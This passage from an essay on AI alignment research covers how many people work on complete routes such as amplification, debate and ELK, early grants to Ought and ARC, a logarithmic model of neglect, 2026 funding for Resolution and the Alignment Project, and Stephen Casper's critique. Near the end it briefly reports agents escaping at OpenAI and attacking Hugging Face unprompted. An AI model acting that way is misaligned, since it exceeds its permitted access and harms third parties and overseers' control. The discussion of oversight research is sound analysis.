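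He offers this as a model of the field and gives no data on who left which problem or why. He also assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and accepts that selection would favour easy problems even if the easy problems were the right ones. The invented figures above would be the same if ELK could not be solved and Alice was wise to leave.

ELK fits his account fairly well. ARC's prize attracted plenty of proposals, but Arb Research estimated that by 2025 no more than ten people were working on heuristic arguments, a related topic. Debate fits less well, because it should have become a large agenda if researchers stay where results come easily. Arb lists only six outputs for debate in 2025, compared with 57 for attacking models to expose their faults. Researchers may have left debate for work where results come even more easily.

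His argument is also about hard problems, which are not the same as complete routes. Debate is the easy option in his example, but it is part of a complete route. Someone could also follow his advice by spending ten years on one difficult part.

### Slow results, few teachers and company jobs

Slow feedback plausibly discourages people from working on complete routes. ARC took at least three years to get from its first paper on heuristic arguments to its first success, which was on random networks. A researcher who builds a monitor for current models can find out within days whether it works.

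The evidence that these routes produce few publishable results is weaker. Arb lists five outputs on heuristic arguments from at most ten people (at least 0.5 each) and six on Kosoy's agenda from three people (2 each). It lists 57 outputs on attacking models from more than 100 people (fewer than 0.6 each). These lists are incomplete and mix papers with blog posts, so they can't establish who publishes more, but they don't suggest that researchers on complete routes publish less. Their work may instead be harder for outsiders to judge. Arb also admits that it mostly finds work on problems that people can already write papers about. The count could miss somebody who spends a year on a plan without publishing, so the field may look slightly more lopsided than it is.

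A shortage of supervisors would make it hard for any of these agendas to grow. Three people working on Kosoy's theory, for example, can't train many students in it. But there seems to be no count of supervisors or of the applicants they turned away, so the shortage is a guess. The closest evidence is Aschenbrenner's remark that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers in 2023 but couldn't find enough very good ones, which suggests a shortage of good researchers as well as of jobs.

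AI companies have hired people who developed complete routes, such as Hubinger, Carlsmith and Leike, who all work at Anthropic. People can still work on a complete route at a company, since Anthropic is pursuing much the same plan as Superalignment did. But a company is more likely to pay for a route that uses its own models, which affects which routes people work on. The number of researchers can also fall quickly when it depends on companies. If the guess of 30 was right, Superalignment alone had more people than the five end-to-end plans combined, and OpenAI dissolved it within a year.

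### Did the approaches stall, or did companies absorb them?

The number of researchers working on complete routes may be small because people had good reason to leave after disappointing results. Ought's experiments were inconclusive, Barnes and Christiano found no general answer to obfuscated arguments, and MIRI gave up most of its technical research.

Aschenbrenner would object that so little effort is almost no evidence about whether alignment is solvable. He wrote that the work done on alignment by 2023 would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole problem is hopeless, but a weaker defence of a particular method. A handful of people can discover a real obstacle to a method, as Barnes and Christiano did, and adding 100 people would not remove it.

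Parts of iterated amplification have also become ordinary laboratory work. AI systems now help rate other models' answers, write critiques and check individual steps, and the people who build these tools appear in the counts under post-training or oversight. Few of them are trying to show that Christiano's full loop would keep a much stronger model aligned. Whether amplification looks successful or abandoned therefore depends on whether a count includes them.

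Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, and their later careers support this explanation better than Wentworth's. Christiano went on to the problem he thought amplification couldn't solve by itself, Shlegeris works at Redwood Research on getting useful work out of models that may be misaligned, and Amodei runs Anthropic. None of them lacked ability or left because they couldn't get funding, and Christiano moved to a harder problem, whereas selection for easy results would predict a move to an easier one. But Wentworth's argument is mainly about newcomers, and the careers of three founders are weak evidence of what newcomers do.

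## Is there a good case for funding whole-problem research?

If only a few dozen people work on whole-problem approaches, one more researcher might make a bigger difference there than in an area that already has many researchers. Funders used this argument to support iterated amplification in 2018.

### The first grants

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $525,000 to Ought, then a new organisation. *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives four reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification "important and neglected". Christiano was excited about Ought's plan, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgment. It expected Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, to notice problems and adjust. It also saw minor signs that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator.

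Most of this case is about people. It doesn't estimate how likely amplification was to work, or how its prospects compared with other research. Christiano had also proposed the method, was advising Open Philanthropy, and was giving Ought a grant of his own. He later joined Ought's board. Open Philanthropy leaned strongly towards renewing its support if Ought's progress looked impressive "to us and our technical advisors", and considered other measures of success less important. A funder needs advice from someone who understands the subject, and in 2018 few people understood amplification. But Christiano's enthusiasm for his own method is weak evidence that it would work, and disinterested experts are harder to find in more neglected subjects.

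Christiano also listed research he wanted to fund in *AI alignment topics*. Among the topics he thought were likely to be neglected, he names amplification, informed oversight and a formal account of corrigibility, though he admits a bias towards topics he considers important. All three are parts of his larger plan, which suggests that a funder can support a whole-problem approach by paying different people to work on its parts, as long as someone keeps track of how the parts fit together.

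The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, recommended $225,000 for Owain Evans at Oxford to study factored cognition. His proposal made a more direct case for the method, arguing that agents trained by existing methods could become unaligned once they became more capable than their overseers. Like Ought, he planned to test factored cognition with people in place of AI.

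Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1,000,000 in 2019, and its *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a third, larger grant. Open Philanthropy later supported ARC on the grounds that ARC's techniques might suit existing systems and still work on future ones. The ARC grant dates come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the funder's records, *Alignment Research Center — General Support* and *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*.

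| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Ought | $525,000 |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Ought | $1,000,000 over two years |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Ought | $1,593,333 |
| Award date unknown | Future of Life Institute | Owain Evans | $225,000 (recommended) |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $1,250,000 over two years |

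These grants add up to about $4.9 million. The table leaves out Christiano's own gift and any other donors, but the sums were small even by the standards of the time. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, gave $30 million through their foundation to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017.

### What Ought did with the money

Ought spent the money on staff and on experiments that were inconclusive. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2020 grant, it didn't mention any of the experiments' results. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgments determined the amount. Given the conditions set in 2018, the renewals suggest that Open Philanthropy's advisers were satisfied, but outsiders can't tell why.

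Ought then turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant. A reader on an online forum was confused about how this related to alignment, since Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas. Stuhlmüller gave two answers. The first was that dividing work into steps that people understand might be safer than training a system end to end on whole tasks, if it could perform as well. Elicit would test this on real work by splitting a scientific question into steps such as finding papers, answering from each abstract and combining the answers. The second was that a tool that helps people reason about difficult questions might improve AI policy and alignment research.

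*Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) describes Ought as an applied machine learning lab. Elicit has since become an independent public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as profit. According to Ought's *Elicit*, Elicit's developers started with literature reviews partly because researchers most wanted help with them. Asked whether anyone was still studying factored cognition, Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, wasn't sure that anyone outside Elicit was.

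Elicit is a reasonable test of whether models can do useful research in steps. But amplification also needs people to catch a deceptive expert by checking the parts of an argument, and a literature search doesn't test that because it involves no deceptive expert. Open Philanthropy had counted Ought's flexibility as a strength, but it also allowed Ought to leave the harder half of the question, about deception, unanswered. The topic may now be more neglected than in 2018.

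Open Philanthropy's three grants to Ought came to only $3.1 million, and Ought's experiments revealed specific problems, such as judges failing to notice missing evidence. That is a fair return on early funding, though the experiments did not show whether factored cognition works.

### How much neglect is worth

The argument from neglect can be made precise with an assumption about returns. Suppose that $n$ people working on an approach produce results worth

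$$V(n) = p \ln n,$$

where $p$ is how promising the approach is. Each doubling of the team then adds the same amount, and one more person adds about $p/n$. If two approaches are equally promising, but one has 10 people and the other has 500, an extra person is worth

$$\frac{1/10}{1/500} = 50$$

times as much on the smaller one. The smaller approach remains the better choice for that person unless it is less than a fiftieth as promising.

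So the best way to divide people between the two approaches is in proportion to their promise. Anyone who accepts the formula and thinks 10 people and 500 people is the right division must also think the approach with 10 is a fiftieth as promising as the one with 500.

The advantage shrinks when a funder adds many people at once. Sixty more people would add $p \ln 7$, or about $1.95p$, on the smaller approach and $p \ln(560/500)$, or about $0.11p$, on the larger one. The ratio therefore falls from 50 to 17.

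The actual ratio may be much lower than 50. By the rough counts for 2025, between 3 and 26 people worked on narrow agendas for every person on a complete route, depending on the definition. A funder who thought complete routes were a tenth as promising as narrow agendas couldn't tell from these figures which to favour.

The assumption of logarithmic returns is also a guess, and it must be wrong for the smallest teams. Because $\ln n$ falls without limit as $n$ approaches zero, the assumption implies that the first person to work on any idea, however bad, is infinitely valuable.

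The return on each added researcher might even rise at first. Suppose most progress comes from pairs of people who check each other's work. A fourth person on a team of three adds three pairs, while a tenth person on a team of nine adds nine. One extra researcher would then achieve little on a very small team, so a funder should pay for a full team or nothing. The new non-profit Resolution makes a similar case for itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it argues that combining theory with automated alignment research requires a large organisation and a lot of computing power.

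The supply of suitable researchers also limits what funding can achieve. If people who are good at narrow work are only a tenth as productive on a complete route, the 50-fold advantage becomes fivefold. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research, so the main shortage is of people who can turn vague concerns into precise questions and choose between directions. He wants the field to stop funding implementation capacity. If he is right, hiring more programmers would do little for a complete route, but a few experienced theorists could help a great deal.

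There is some evidence that funding is also a constraint. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2025, there were more good applications than the fund could support. But a good application for a small project doesn't show that the applicant could develop a plan for the whole problem.

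An approach may also be neglected because people looked at it and left. A funder who thinks an approach has a 50% chance of being hopeless should halve its expected promise, which reduces a 50-fold advantage to 25-fold. That advantage would disappear only if the funder were 98% sure the approach was hopeless, but a threefold advantage would disappear at 67%. Researchers have already found serious obstacles to amplification and debate, so these approaches were not simply overlooked.

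All these answers depend on $p$, which nobody can measure. *What just happened?* warns that when people in AI safety justify research by its marginal impact, they can choose from many imaginable futures the ones that make their own work look valuable. A funder can get almost any result from the formula by changing a guess about promise. The formula is therefore most useful for working out what somebody would have to believe to prefer one kind of research, and is a poor substitute for examining the research itself.

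### The money in 2026

Far more money is available now than Ought ever had. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at over £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and chose 60, about one in 13 of those who applied.

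The institute describes three of the 60 projects. The first is LawZero's Scientist AI, a complete route to alignment. In the second, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the incentives and rules around AI systems, including what the systems should remember or forget. The third, at Stanford, tests a training method whose results may be easier to predict. The second and third are narrow agendas, but both could help a complete route.

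OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that today's dominant methods may not scale as it expects, in which case the field will need foundational and "uncorrelated" work from outside the companies. This argument for variety supports whole-problem research only for approaches that could succeed where the companies' own methods fail, as Scientist AI might and another version of human feedback probably wouldn't. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects the fund selects.

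Coefficient Giving's stated priorities don't single out whole-problem approaches. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divide its work into making AI capabilities visible, developing safeguards, and building up the field's people and institutions, which they consider a severe bottleneck. The safeguards they value include scalable oversight, interpretability, classifiers and security. They also mention a $40 million call for technical safety research.

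In July 2026, however, Coefficient Giving announced its largest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). The recipient, Resolution, is only a few months old. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full amount is 33 times the total in the table of early grants. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, is one of Resolution's founders. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders expect theory to help them decide which automated research is worth pursuing, since a proof can rule out a direction that would otherwise take many experiments to test.

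Whether Resolution is working on a complete route is debatable. Automated alignment research is a whole-problem approach, but Resolution has several research bets and no single plan, and it also promises to look for evidence that alignment is hard.

The answer largely determines what share of recent money supports complete routes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. That grant, the grant to Resolution, the $40 million call and the Alignment Project (about $36 million) total about $272 million. Suppose the call and the Redwood grant pay only for narrow work.

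| What counts as a complete route | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI alone, at the £1 million top of the fund's usual range | $1.3 million | 0.5% |
| A third of the Alignment Project, as in its three examples | $12 million | 4% |
| That third and Resolution | $172 million | 63% |

These figures are very rough, because the grants cover different periods, three showcase projects are a poor sample of 60, and the total leaves out the companies' own research and money that LawZero and ARC get elsewhere. But they suggest that whole-problem research is no longer uniformly underfunded. Theory combined with automation now has a large budget, while factored cognition has no comparable programme and Kosoy's theory has only a handful of researchers. Neglect is therefore a much better argument for funding these two than for funding whole-problem research in general.

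Much of the other new money is going to separate topics. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on openly released models. Its suggested topics include improving these models' defensive skills more than their offensive ones. A grant of that size could pay for testing one step of a whole-problem approach, but not for developing the full approach.

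Even the supply of money depends on AI companies. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding won't arrive until two of them sell shares to the public. Tuna and Moskovitz hold an Anthropic stake in a non-profit vehicle, and Forbes India put the stake's value at about $500 million in November 2025. Safety funders may therefore have most to give when the companies are growing fastest. That timing is convenient, but the financial link also gives researchers a reason to want funders with no stake in the companies they study.

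### The case for less alignment research

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards and governance, thinks some of this research is harmful. In June 2026 he told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he was pretty sure he would press a button to halt research on automated alignment, scalable oversight and superalignment, the methods behind the best-known whole-problem approaches. He would keep research that removes dangerous abilities from models, and he supports a pause in AI development.

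Casper puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–10%, but he expects most of the danger to come from reckless or malicious people and from the concentration of power. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), he compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers can make a bomb that reliably does what its owners want and the world is still in danger of nuclear war. In the interview he added that recent failures, such as ChatGPT's excessive flattery of users, had causes that researchers already understood by the end of 2023. Better alignment methods don't help if developers fail to use the ones they have. He also thinks alignment research lets companies present themselves as safe while they avoid harder questions about their power.

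His most original argument is that safer AI might lead companies to use so much more of it that the total risk rises. This is based on the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase the total use of coal. Suppose a company deploys ten powerful systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If alignment research halves the risk per system and the company responds by deploying 25, the chance rises to 11.8%.

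This objection is especially strong against Christiano's version of alignment, which was meant to add almost nothing to a system's cost and so would give companies less reason to wait. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped do suggest that fear of an accident can slow a company down. But the paradox requires use to grow faster than risk per system falls. If research cut that risk a hundredfold, a company would need about 100 times as many deployments to cancel the benefit. Casper finds such a response plausible but doesn't estimate its size.

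Readers of Casper's essay replied that alignment can be necessary without being sufficient. One compared it to the strictest biological safety laboratories, which aren't a waste of effort just because some scientists study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. The reader argued that society needs some people to develop good precautions and others to make sure everyone uses them. Casper agreed that such laboratories are worth having, but he complained that AI companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies, and that progress on it also brings dangerous systems sooner.

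Another reader argued that AI systems much more capable than people would change today's institutional problems beyond recognition, and could help solve many of them if aligned. Casper distrusts plans that expect existing institutions to lose control, because people can use such plans to justify harmful actions.

Casper and Shapira disagree most about whether current methods are good enough. Casper thinks they probably are, and that the world will usually get a chance to correct mistakes. Shapira expects no second chance with superintelligence. The attack on Hugging Face came a month after their conversation, and either could cite it as support. Hugging Face survived and OpenAI improved its safeguards, as Casper would expect. But the agents belonged to a leading developer, and no malicious user had told them to attack, which makes it harder to believe that alignment is already good enough.

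Casper's objection is strongest against grants for work that companies would pay for anyway because it lets them release products sooner. It is much weaker against research that might show a whole-problem approach doesn't work. If a company is relying on debate to supervise its next model, and independent researchers find that the judge can't detect planted errors, the company has less reason to go ahead. Philanthropists are well placed to pay for such tests because a company that hopes to release the model has little incentive to look for a result that would stop the release.
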